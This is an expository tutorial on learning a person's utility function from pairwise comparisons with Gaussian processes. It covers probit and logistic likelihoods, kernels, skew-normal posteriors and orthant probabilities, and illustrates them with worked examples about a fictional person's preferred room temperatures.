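# Learning human utilities from pairwise comparisons with Gaussian processes

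## Utilities, noisy choices and Gaussian processes

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. It usually uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two options, x and y, and says which is better. We write x ≻ y when the person prefers x to y. The answers reflect a utility function f, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes better. Nobody observes f directly, so a statistical model has to infer it from the answers and track the remaining uncertainty. One way is to start with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and update it with the answers.

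Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, illustrate the task with a fictional person, Alice, and the temperature of her home. The options are the whole degrees from 10 to 25 °C. Alice likes one temperature for exercise, another for work and another for relaxing, so her utility has three peaks. She answers 19 of the 120 possible questions, saying for example that she prefers 19 degrees to 15, 20 to 14 and 23 to 25. None of the 19 questions includes 18 degrees, and the model fitted to these answers leaves it uncertain whether she prefers 20 to 18. After 40 answers, the model's probability that she prefers 20 is close to one, although that pair is still not among the questions. Alice's answers come from a known curve and contain no mistakes, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real people.

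### Why ask for comparisons

Alice could instead rate each temperature from one to ten. If both kinds of answer are equally noisy, ratings should be more informative than comparisons, because a rating can take ten values and a comparison only two, and ratings can be turned into comparisons by sorting them.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned to give either scores or comparisons. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, and workers finished them faster in all seven. In the task of judging how much of a box a circle fills, direct comparisons had an error rate of 6% and a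 median time of 98 seconds, compared with 17% and 181 seconds for scoring.

Most of the gaps were smaller, such as 40% against 42% for counting spelling mistakes. Five of the tasks also had right answers, unlike Alice's question. Two were matters of opinion, where "error" meant only that workers disagreed with one another. On those, comparisons did better for the relevance of image search results and slightly worse for advertising tag-lines.

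*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on taste. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating, with the same five experts for each painting. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. However, agreement between experts is only a proxy for how reliably one person's answers reflect that person's own utility, which is what matters with Alice. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a small survey in which comparisons took about 60% less time than ratings but did not consistently improve agreement. The evidence that comparisons are faster therefore looks strong. They are also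 more accurate in most tests, but often only modestly.

Shah and colleagues proved that, for the same number of evenly spread answers, the estimation error falls at the same rate with ratings and comparisons, up to constant factors. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each answer is, and even a modest difference can decide it. Comparisons also help when nobody has a sensible scale to rate on. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, came to the subject from taste testing, where judging two samples at a time also limits sensory fatigue. However, comparisons produce a scale with arbitrary units, so Zhao and colleagues needed ratings to tie theirs to a one-to-five scale.

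### When a utility function exists

Talk of a utility function presumes that Alice's preferences hang together well enough for numbers to describe them, and there is an exact answer to how well. A preference relation ≻ on a set of options records which options she strictly prefers to which. A function f represents the relation if x ≻ y holds exactly when f(x) > f(y). On a finite set, as Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, such a function exists if and only if the relation has two properties:

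- It is asymmetric: if Alice prefers x to y, she does not also prefer y to x.
- It is negatively transitive: if she prefers x to y, then for any other option z she prefers x to z, or z to y, or both.

If a person prefers 20 degrees to 14, then 17 degrees cannot be on a par with both for her, so it must be worse than 20 or better than 14.

The ordering of numbers has both properties, so any relation that f represents has them too. To prove the converse, let f(x) be the number of options that x beats. Suppose x ≻ y, and take any z that y beats. Negative transitivity requires y ≻ x or x ≻ z, and asymmetry rules out y ≻ x, so x beats z as well. Thus x beats everything that y beats, plus y itself, so f(x) > f(y). Now suppose Alice prefers neither x nor y to the other. If x beats some z, negative transitivity requires x ≻ y or y ≻ z. Since she does not prefer x to y, y must beat z. The same holds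 with x and y exchanged, so both beat the same options and f(x) = f(y).

Counting victories is one way to define f, but any increasing transformation of it gives the same order. For infinite sets, such as all temperatures between 10 and 25, the theorem requires further topological conditions, which the economist Gérard Debreu provided in 1954.

### Noisy choices

If Alice is asked to choose between 19 and 20 degrees on ten different evenings, she may not give the same answer each time. If we take every answer as her exact preference, a single reversal violates asymmetry, and no utility function fits. Random utility models allow for reversals by keeping f fixed and adding noise. On each occasion, Alice compares f(x) plus one random disturbance with f(y) plus another, and picks the option with the larger sum.

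The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that each item, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces an impression that fluctuates. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing of items under which these impressions follow a normal distribution. How often one item beats another then measures the distance between them.

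In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, every item has the same spread σ and the fluctuations are independent. The difference between two impressions then has standard deviation s = √2 σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((f(x) − f(y))/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If Alice picks 20 degrees over 14 84% of the time, her utility for 20 degrees is higher by s, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but later work on Gaussian processes adopted it.

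None of this requires a physical measurement of the items. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone concluded from this that there is no objective standard by which a single judgment could be correct. That suits utilities well, because a surprising answer from Alice counts as noise only relative to her other answers.

A close relative of this model uses the logistic curve in place of the normal one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it carries their names. Each option has a positive worth π, and

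P(x ≻ y) = π(x) / (π(x) + π(y)).

With f = log π this becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(y)))), so the choice probability again depends only on the difference in utility. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same form from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The logistic form also follows from random utility if the disturbances have an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one.

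Bradley fits the model to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted worths of versions 1 and 2 are 0.108 and 0.519, which gives version 2 an 83% chance of beating version 1. Version 2 actually won 112 of their 140 comparisons, or 80%, and a formal test gives no reason to doubt the model. It also matters whose utility the model describes. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Their pooled answers show almost no preference between diets, although the judges disagreed.

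The choice between the normal and logistic curves makes little practical difference. Bradley reports, as do Hamilton and colleagues, that the two usually give very similar fits. A more serious limitation is that, in their classical form, both models estimate a separate number for each option. Bradley notes that the comparisons must therefore link all the options into one connected network. Alice's first 19 answers leave 18 degrees outside that network, so the classical models cannot estimate its utility. A person could still guess that she would like 18 degrees, because it is close to 19, which she seems to like.

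### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process expresses that common-sense assumption mathematically. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook, define it as a family of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the utilities f(x), one for each possible temperature. A mean function and a kernel fully specify the process. Modellers usually set the mean to zero. The kernel k(x, x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'), so it determines how much an answer about one option affects the estimated utility of another.

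A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = a² exp(−(x − x')² / (2ℓ²)),

where a sets how widely utilities vary overall and the length-scale ℓ is, roughly, the distance over which f can change appreciably. Benavoli and Azzimonti use ℓ = 1.5 degrees for Alice. The correlation between her utilities at 18 and 19 degrees is then 0.80. Between 18 and 20 it is 0.41, and between 18 and 25 it is practically zero. Learning that she likes 19 therefore raises the estimate for 18 a good deal and leaves 25 where it was. The kernel contains no assumption that utility rises or falls with temperature, or that it has a single peak. It does contain the assumption that utility varies smoothly, and for a person with a sharp threshold that would be wrong.

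### Bayes' rule and the case with an exact answer

Bayes' rule turns a distribution held before seeing the data into one that takes the data into account. For data D it reads

p(f | D) = p(D | f) p(f) / p(D).

The prior p(f) is the Gaussian process before any answers are observed. The likelihood p(D | f) is the probability of the observed answers if f were the true utility function. Their product, divided by the evidence p(D), is the posterior p(f | D). The evidence is the probability of the data averaged over all functions under the prior.

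Suppose for a moment that Alice does give ratings. She rates n temperatures, and each rating yᵢ equals f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the rated temperatures, I the identity matrix, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between a temperature x and each of the rated ones. The posterior is then another Gaussian process, with

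mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

cov(x, x') = k(x, x') − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x').

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the ratings, and the posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus a term for the information gained from the ratings. Suppose a = 1, ℓ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, and Alice rates 19 degrees one unit above average. The estimate at 19 degrees rises from 0 to 0.8, short of the full unit because the rating is noisy, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45. At 20 degrees the estimate becomes 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.70. At 25 degrees both are almost unchanged. The posterior covariance depends on which options were rated but not on the rating values y, a point that Garnett's textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* makes in terms of correlations.

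These formulas are exact, and the reason is simple algebra. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function. The log prior is quadratic in the utilities, and so is the log likelihood, since it penalises the squared distance between each rating and the corresponding utility. The sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, so the posterior is Gaussian, and its mean and covariance say everything about it. Statisticians call a prior and likelihood that fit together in this way conjugate. The evidence has a formula as well:

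log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

Here the first term measures fit and the second penalises flexibility, so the evidence is useful for setting ℓ and σ. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and noise of 0.1, then fitted it with the wrong length-scales. At 0.3, the fitted noise dropped almost to zero and the curve bent to pass through nearly every point. At 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and the model treated most of the signal as noise. The evidence was clearly higher for the original settings. Most of the computation goes into factorising an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³ and is trivial for sixteen temperatures.

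A comparison gives no number y to put into these formulas. Its likelihood is the S-shaped curve Φ, whose logarithm is not quadratic, so multiplying the likelihood by a Gaussian prior no longer gives a Gaussian.

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani ran into this problem when they joined the two traditions in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). They put a Gaussian process prior on the utilities and Thurstone's Gaussian noise on the answers, then approximated the posterior. Most earlier machine-learning methods had treated each pair as a separate item to classify, so the size of the task grew with the number of comparisons m. In Chu and Ghahramani's method, the size of the matrices depends only on the number of distinct options n. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial is the current survey of later work and sets out nine models, including some for people who cannot tell similar options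 apart or who weigh several conflicting utilities. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) teaches Gaussian processes and the Bradley–Terry model together in its opening chapter, as groundwork for methods that train language models on human comparisons.

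## How a comparison becomes evidence about an unknown utility function

Alice says she prefers 19 degrees to 15. That answer is more probable under some utility functions than under others, so we can use Bayes' rule to learn about her utility function from it. To do this, the model must specify how likely Alice would be to give each answer if f were her true utility function.

### From a strict rule to the probit likelihood

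Suppose first that Alice never makes a mistake. The likelihood is then

P(x ≻ y | f) = 1 if f(x) > f(y), and 0 otherwise.

Chu and Ghahramani start from this rule. If we drew thousands of functions from the Gaussian process prior and applied the rule, we would discard every function that gives 15 degrees at least as much utility as 19. About half of the functions would remain, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Each further answer would remove more of them.

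The rule fails if a person reverses even one choice, because no function then fits all the comparisons and Bayes' rule would divide by a marginal likelihood of zero. The rule also ignores the size of differences in utility, so a function in which 19 degrees is barely better than 15 gets the same likelihood as one in which it is far better.

Thurstone's noise cures both. Case V adds independent Gaussian disturbances v(x) and v(y), each with variance σ², to the two utilities. Alice picks x when f(x) + v(x) > f(y) + v(y), or equivalently when

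v(y) − v(x) < f(x) − f(y).

The left-hand side is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2σ², so this happens with probability

P(x ≻ y | f) = Φ((f(x) − f(y))/s), with s = √2 σ.

This is the probit likelihood. It gives 50% when the two utilities are equal and approaches the strict rule as s shrinks towards zero. Benavoli and Azzimonti also derive the same curve from a different assumption, that Alice cannot always tell two similar temperatures apart but has to answer anyway. For a single comparison, the two derivations differ only in the constant √2.

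Benavoli and Azzimonti tested the probit likelihood by simulating a less reliable Alice. With s = 0.05, two of her 19 answers were wrong: she chose both 15 and 21 degrees over 19. These errors do not contradict her other answers, so under the strict rule they would have counted as true. The probit model gives some weight to utility functions under which they are mistakes. After 40 answers with the same noise, the model again gave a probability close to one that she prefers 20 degrees to 18, which she does.

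Only the ratio of utility to noise matters in this formula. Wu and Gardner (2026) point out in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that a modeller can absorb the noise parameter into the scale of f. The numerical examples below therefore set s = 1, so Alice picks the better option 84% of the time when its utility is one unit higher.

### Gumbel noise and the logistic likelihood

Gaussian noise is a conventional choice, and the Bradley–Terry model uses extreme-value noise instead. This noise has a Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail. Statisticians use it to model the largest of many random values. A standard Gumbel variable falls below v with probability exp(−e^(−v)).

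To derive the choice probability, let t be the noisy utility of x, that is, f(x) plus its disturbance. Its density is e^(f(x)−t) exp(−e^(f(x)−t)). Given t, Alice picks x if the noisy utility of y falls below t, which has probability exp(−e^(f(y)−t)). Multiplying the two gives

e^(f(x)−t) exp(−c e^(−t)), where c = e^(f(x)) + e^(f(y)).

It remains to integrate over all values of t. Substituting w = e^(−t) turns the integral into that of e^(f(x)) e^(−cw) for w from 0 to infinity, which equals e^(f(x))/c. So

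P(x ≻ y | f) = e^(f(x)) / (e^(f(x)) + e^(f(y))) = 1/(1 + e^(−(f(x)−f(y)))).

This is the logistic likelihood. We cannot tell from pairwise answers whether the noise is Gumbel, because the distribution's mirror image, with its long tail on the left, gives the same curve. For choices among three or more options, however, Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a 1977 theorem by Yellott that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the choices obey Luce's axiom only when the noise is Gumbel.

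To put the two curves on the same scale, the table measures utility differences in standard deviations of the noise. EPFL notes on choice models give the variance of a standard Gumbel variable as π²/6, so the difference of two has variance π²/3, or a standard deviation of about 1.81.

| Utility difference | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 86.0% |
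| 2 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.57% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.93% |

The logistic and probit curves differ by about two percentage points in the middle, and a fitted model can narrow that gap by adjusting its scale. They also combine preferences in nearly the same way. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Good derived the logistic model in 1955 from the property that odds multiply. If Alice picks x over y three times out of four, and y over z three times out of four, the logistic curve gives odds of nine to one that she picks x over z, or 90%, and the probit curve gives 91%.

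The two curves differ more in the tails. At a difference of four standard deviations, the logistic curve makes a wrong answer about 22 times as probable as the probit curve does. The log of that probability falls roughly with the square of the difference under the probit, but only linearly under the logistic. If Alice presses the wrong button when asked about 20 and 10 degrees, her mistake will therefore distort a probit fit more than a logistic one. Work on Gaussian processes still mostly uses the probit likelihood, which is easier to combine with a Gaussian prior.

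### Many answers at once

Alice gives many answers, and a matrix keeps track of them. Number the n distinct options and collect their utilities in a vector f. Then build a matrix W with one row for each of the m comparisons and one column for each option. Each row has +1 in the winner's column, −1 in the loser's and zeros elsewhere. Three of Alice's original answers, 19 ≻ 15, 19 ≻ 21 and 20 ≻ 21, give this matrix:

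| Answer | 15° | 19° | 20° | 21° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ≻ 15 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 ≻ 21 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 ≻ 21 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Multiplying W by f gives a vector of m utility differences, winner minus loser. The comparisons depend on f only through Wf, and the probability of all the answers is a product with one factor for each:

p(D | f) = Φ((Wf)₁/s) × Φ((Wf)₂/s) × … × Φ((Wf)ₘ/s).

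If Alice's utilities for the four temperatures are 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, the differences are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the likelihood is 0.84 × 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.40. Reversing the signs of all three differences lowers it to 0.015. The likelihood ratio from the three answers, which leaves out the prior, is therefore about 27 to 1 in favour of the first set of utilities.

The same product can also include factors for other kinds of answer. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) uses a Gaussian factor for each measured value and a probit factor for each comparison to learn one function from both. In the paper's illustration, the measurements cover only the left part of the function, and everything the model learns about the right part comes from 30 comparisons.

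Multiplying the factors is valid only if the answers are independent given f. This means that Alice's first answer helps predict her second only by providing evidence about f, so it would not help someone who already knew f exactly. If one draughty evening distorts several answers in the same direction, the assumption fails and the model becomes too confident. Papers often mention this assumption only briefly, as *DT-PBO* (2025) does while proposing decision trees as a more interpretable alternative to Gaussian processes.

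### Comparisons as classification

Each answer can also be seen as a yes-or-no label on a pair of options, which makes preference learning a case of binary classification. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, worked out the exact correspondence. Define

g(x, y) = f(x) − f(y)

and set s = 1. Alice then prefers x with probability Φ(g(x, y)), which is the likelihood of an ordinary Gaussian process classifier whose hidden function is g.

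The classifier also needs a prior on g, and the prior on f supplies it. Differences of jointly Gaussian variables are jointly Gaussian, so g is itself a Gaussian process. Expanding the covariance of f(x) − f(y) with f(x') − f(y') gives its kernel:

k(x, x') − k(x, y') − k(y, x') + k(y, y').

Houlsby and colleagues call kernels of this form preference judgement kernels. If K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between single options, the new kernel's values for the m observed pairs form the matrix W K Wᵀ.

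With Alice's kernel (a = 1 and ℓ = 1.5 degrees), the preference for 20 over 14 degrees has a correlation of 0.81 with the preference for 19 over 15. Learning that Alice prefers 19 to 15 raises the probability that she will choose 20 over 14 from 50% to 68%. The preference for 20 over 14 has a correlation of exactly −1 with the preference for 14 over 20, because they are the same comparison in reverse.

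This correspondence lets modellers reuse the methods and software of classification, but it also raises the question of why they need a utility function. They could train any classifier to take two options and predict the winner. The advantage of the preference kernel is that every function g drawn from it satisfies

g(x, z) = g(x, y) + g(y, z).

If both terms on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. The learned utilities therefore always give transitive preferences, even if Alice's noisy answers form a cycle. An arbitrary classifier has no such constraint and has to learn transitivity from examples.

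Benavoli and Azzimonti measured the difference by letting Alice's utility depend on humidity as well as temperature. They trained three models on 130 comparisons, tested each on 60 others, and repeated this 50 times. The model with the preference kernel predicted 95% of the answers correctly. A Gaussian process classifier with an ordinary kernel on pairs predicted 86% correctly, and a small neural network 85%, although both were trained on every pair in both orders. When an answer followed by transitivity from two others in the training data, the preference kernel was always correct, and the other two models were correct 94% of the time. The simulated Alice does have a utility function, so the test favours a model that assumes one. Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe a kernel without transitivity, for people whose preferences are circular.

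A second advantage is that the model has less to learn, because the utilities of individual options determine the preference in every pair. The 98 combinations of temperature and humidity in the experiment make 4,753 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options. Benavoli and Azzimonti turned film ratings by 50 people into 2.68 million comparisons among 650 films. Their model had at most 32,500 utilities to learn, one for each person and film. It predicted 90% of held-out preferences, compared with 71% for a standard recommendation method.

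### What the kernel assumes about a person

The kernel determines how Alice's answers extend to temperatures she has not compared, so choosing a kernel means making assumptions about her taste. In the squared-exponential kernel, the amplitude a matters only relative to the noise s, and the ratio a/s represents how decisive she is. Suppose she compares two temperatures so far apart that their utilities are unrelated. On average, she would choose the one with higher utility about 80% of the time if a = s, and about 93% of the time if a = 3s.

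The length-scale also matters when the temperatures are close. At ℓ = 1.5 and a = s, the expected success rate drops from 80% to 68% when the choice is between 19 and 20 degrees. The model thus reflects the common experience that similar options are harder to choose between.

When options have several features, each can have its own length-scale:

k(x, x') = a² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ')² / (2ℓᵢ²)).

These length-scales determine which features matter. Consider two rooms at 20 degrees, one with 35% humidity and the other with 50%. If the length-scale for humidity is 10 percentage points, the difference between their utilities has a prior standard deviation of 1.16a, so Alice may well care about the difference. If it is 100 points, the standard deviation is 0.15a, which makes her nearly indifferent. Chu and Ghahramani suggest setting these parameters by maximising the evidence, so that the model can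 learn from the comparisons to ignore irrelevant features.

Other kernels encode different prior beliefs about the utility function. With a linear kernel, utility is a weighted sum of the features, as in the standard choice models of economics. This model could learn that Alice likes warmth, but it could not fit her three peaks. The options also need not be points on a scale, as long as we can measure how similar they are. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), the options are language models, and the kernel reflects how similar their capabilities are, so a user's preference between two models also changes the estimates for models the user has never tried.

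### A worked example

A single answer is enough to show the kernel's effect. Let A be 19 degrees, B 15 degrees and C 18 degrees. Alice says she prefers A to B, and nobody has asked her about C. All prior means are zero, and a = s = 1.

Wu and Gardner give an exact formula for the new mean of f(C), and a short argument leads to it. Alice's answer tells us that Z = f(A) − f(B) + noise is positive. Before the answer, Z was Gaussian with mean zero. The mean of such a variable, once we know it is positive, is 0.80 times its standard deviation (0.80 is √(2/π)). The estimate of f(C) then moves in proportion to its covariance with Z, which is k(C, A) − k(C, B). The result is

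new mean of f(C) = 0.80 × (k(C, A) − k(C, B)) / √(Var[f(A) − f(B)] + s²).

The estimate for C therefore rises if C is more similar to A than to B, and falls if C is more similar to B. If C is at 17 degrees, halfway between the two, the estimate does not change. The table gives the change for four temperatures.

| Length-scale | 15° (B) | 18° (C) | 19° (A) | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.46 | +0.06 | +0.46 | 0.00 |
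| 1.5 | −0.45 | +0.31 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.23 |

With ℓ = 0.5, the answer gives information almost only about the two temperatures in the question. With ℓ = 1.5, the gain at 18 degrees is two-thirds of the gain at 19.

With an even longer length-scale, ℓ = 5, the gain at 18 degrees shrinks to 0.09, because 18 degrees now closely resembles both the winner and the loser. The largest of the four gains is at 25 degrees, which Alice was not asked about. When utility can change only slowly, a preference for 19 over 15 suggests that it is rising with temperature, and the model extends the rise beyond 19. This would be badly wrong for Alice, since 25 degrees loses every comparison it appears in among her first 19 answers. A few more questions would correct it, but after one answer the estimate for 25 degrees depends entirely on the choice of kernel.

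The factor of 0.80 applies when the model gives both answers equal probability beforehand. In Wu and Gardner's general formula, the factor is smaller for expected answers and larger for surprising ones. It is 0.29 for an answer the model had given a probability of 84%, and 1.53 for an answer it had given 16%. Other things equal, the surprising answer moves the estimates about five times as far. The formula is exact only if f has a Gaussian distribution before the answer, which is no longer true after the first comparison.

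## Why the exact posterior cannot be computed

After Alice's first answer, we can work out everything in the posterior by hand. After a few hundred answers, its formula still fits on one line, but nobody knows a practical way to compute its mean exactly. The difficulty is the evidence, the denominator of Bayes' rule, which had a Gaussian formula for ratings but is an integral with one dimension for every answer when we use comparisons.

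### One comparison, worked in full

Take two options, A and B, with independent utilities that each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let s = 1. A person says A ≻ B. As in the earlier example, this means that Z = f(A) − f(B) + noise is positive. Z has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and its covariance with f(A) is 1. Wu and Gardner's formula then gives

mean of f(A) = 0.798 × 1/√3 = 0.461,

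and −0.461 for f(B).

For the variance, write d for f(A) − f(B), which had variance 2 before the answer. A Gaussian variable loses a fraction 2/π of its variance once we know that it lies above its mean. The covariance of d with Z is 2, so the part of d's variance that Z accounts for is 2²/3, and d loses the same fraction of that part:

variance of d = 2 − (2/π) × 4/3 = 1.151.

If the person had reported the value of Z itself, the variance would have fallen by 4/3, to 0.667. Knowing only the sign of Z gives 64% of that reduction.

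Suppose we ask the same question again. The second answer depends on the same d but new noise, so the two noisy differences have a correlation of 2/3. Two jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), which is 0.366 here. Dividing by 1/2, the probability that A wins the first time, gives a probability of 0.732 that A wins again.

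### Why the result is not Gaussian

The posterior density of d is the prior density times the likelihood, divided by 1/2:

p(d | A ≻ B) = 2 × N(d; 0, 2) × Φ(d),

where N(d; 0, 2) is the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance 2. Statisticians call this a skew-normal density. Before the answer, d = 3 and d = −3 were equally probable. Afterwards 3 is about 740 times as probable as −3. In a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior, the ratio would be only about 120.

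A Gaussian's log density has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the log posterior here, −d²/4 + log Φ(d) plus a constant, varies with d. For large positive d, Φ(d) is close to one, so the density falls off like the prior, with variance 2. For large negative d, log Φ(d) behaves like −d²/2, so the density falls off like a Gaussian with variance 2/3. The answer nearly rules out A being much worse than B but does little to limit how much better A might be. This asymmetry puts the density's peak at 0.77 and its mean at 0.92.

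The posterior is most skewed for people who answer decisively, with little noise. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (Durante, 2018) works out the same one-observation case for ordinary yes-or-no data. Translated to comparisons, the skew depends on the prior standard deviation of d divided by s. The usual skewness coefficient is 0.27 in our example. It drops to 0.02 if s = 3, and rises to almost 1 as the noise vanishes and the posterior becomes the right half of a bell curve.

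A second answer brings out another difference from ratings:

| Answers so far | Mean of d | Variance of d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| A, then A again | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.58 |

Here the posterior variance of d depends on the person's answers. It is lower if they choose A once and B once than if they choose A both times, because switching suggests that the two options have similar utilities, while choosing A twice doesn't show how much better A is.

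### The posterior after many comparisons

For m answers we use the matrix W again. The i-th answer means that the i-th entry of Wf + noise is positive, so the evidence is the probability that all m entries are positive at once. Before any answers, Wf + noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

Σ = W K Wᵀ + s²I.

Write Φₘ(Σ) for the probability that m such variables are all positive. It is known as an orthant probability, because an orthant is the many-dimensional version of a quadrant. The exact posterior is then

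p(f | D) = N(f; 0, K) × Φ((Wf)₁/s) × … × Φ((Wf)ₘ/s) / Φₘ(Σ).

This distribution belongs to a known family, the unified skew-normal. Durante proved this for probit regression with a Gaussian prior, and Benavoli and colleagues extended the result to Gaussian processes and comparisons, where the posterior is a skew Gaussian process. The family includes the ordinary Gaussian as the case with no comparisons. It is also conjugate to the probit likelihood, so the posterior after one answer can serve as the prior for the next. Each new answer adds a row to W and leaves the kernel matrix K unchanged. The answers affect only the parameters that control skewness, whose number grows with m.

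Durante also gives a representation that makes the posterior easier to picture. Imagine that Alice had reported the whole vector z of her m noisy utility differences. We could then use the rating formulas, and f would be Gaussian with

mean K Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ z and covariance K − K Wᵀ Σ⁻¹ W K.

In fact she reported only the signs, so the posterior is an average of these Gaussians over every z whose entries are all positive, weighted by each z's prior probability. The Gaussians all have the same covariance, which is easy to compute, and their means are a fixed matrix times z, so the only hard part is averaging over z.

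Most of the quantities we want reduce to orthant probabilities:

- The evidence is Φₘ(Σ) itself.
- The probability of the next answer is the evidence with that answer included, divided by the evidence without it. This is how 0.366 divided by 0.5 gave 0.732.
- The posterior mean, by Durante's formula, takes m + 1 of them, one in m dimensions and the others in m − 1.

With two or three comparisons, arcsine formulas give the evidence. With four or more, no formula that simple is known for the general case, so we have to evaluate the integral numerically. We can also write the evidence as an integral over the n utilities, which helps when there are many more answers than options, but a grid over the utilities is still too large. Alice's first 19 answers involve 14 temperatures, and a grid with 20 utility values for each would have more than 10¹⁸ points.

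Ridgway (2014), in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension*, reports that above about ten dimensions the methods in use rely on random simulation. The standard simulator draws the variables one at a time, each from the range the constraints allow given the earlier draws, and multiplies together the probabilities of falling in those ranges. Ridgway proved that for at least one kind of covariance the suitably scaled variance of this estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and proposed a more stable alternative. Both Durante and Benavoli et al. put the practical limit for computing Φₘ at a few hundred observations.

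### The logistic likelihood

Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the logistic likelihood is not conjugate to the Gaussian process and that no expression like the skew Gaussian process is available for the resulting posterior.

Exact calculation can fail even with a single comparison. In our example, the probability of the first answer is 1/2 because A and B start out equal. If A had started as the favourite, that probability would be the average of a logistic curve over a Gaussian, an integral with no known closed form. The posterior mean requires a similar integral even when the options start out equal.

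However, a computer can evaluate a one-dimensional integral to many decimal places in an instant. If we scale the logistic curve so that its noise also has standard deviation 1, the mean of f(A) is 0.467, compared with 0.461 for the probit. So the lack of a formula doesn't show that a number is hard to compute. To show that the evidence is hard to compute, we need an argument about how much computation it requires.

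### Counting rankings

The argument is simplest when Alice makes no mistakes and the utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Every complete ranking of the n options is then equally probable, with probability 1/n!. The strict rule keeps only the rankings that agree with all the answers, so

evidence = (number of complete rankings that agree with the answers) / n!

Take the three answers from the earlier table, 19 ≻ 15, 19 ≻ 21 and 20 ≻ 21. Four temperatures have 24 possible rankings, and five of them agree with the answers (best first):

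- 20, 19, 15, 21
- 20, 19, 21, 15
- 19, 20, 15, 21
- 19, 20, 21, 15
- 19, 15, 20, 21

The evidence is 5/24, or 0.208. The Gaussian integral gives the same value. The three utility differences have correlations of ½, ½ and 0, and the arcsine formula for three variables gives 1/8 + (π/6 + π/6)/(4π) = 5/24. With noise of s = 1, the correlations become ⅓, ⅓ and 0, and the evidence falls to 0.179.

The list also gives probabilities for comparisons that Alice hasn't made. She prefers 19 to 20 in three of the five rankings, so the model gives that preference a probability of 60%. The probability that she prefers 20 to 15 is 80%.

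We can count the rankings in larger cases by repeating one step. For each option that no remaining option beats, we put it at the top and count the rankings of the rest, then add up the counts. With 20 degrees at the top there are two rankings, and with 19 there are three. For all 19 of Alice's original answers, this method finds 10,859,394 consistent rankings out of about 87 billion rankings of the 14 temperatures, so the evidence is about 1 in 8,000. For 19 unrelated coin tosses, it would be 1 in 524,288. The evidence is higher here because many of the answers make one another more likely.

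These figures assume that neighbouring temperatures are unrelated, but Alice's kernel relates them. A smooth kernel makes some rankings more probable than others, so we would have to add up the rankings' probabilities instead of counting the rankings.

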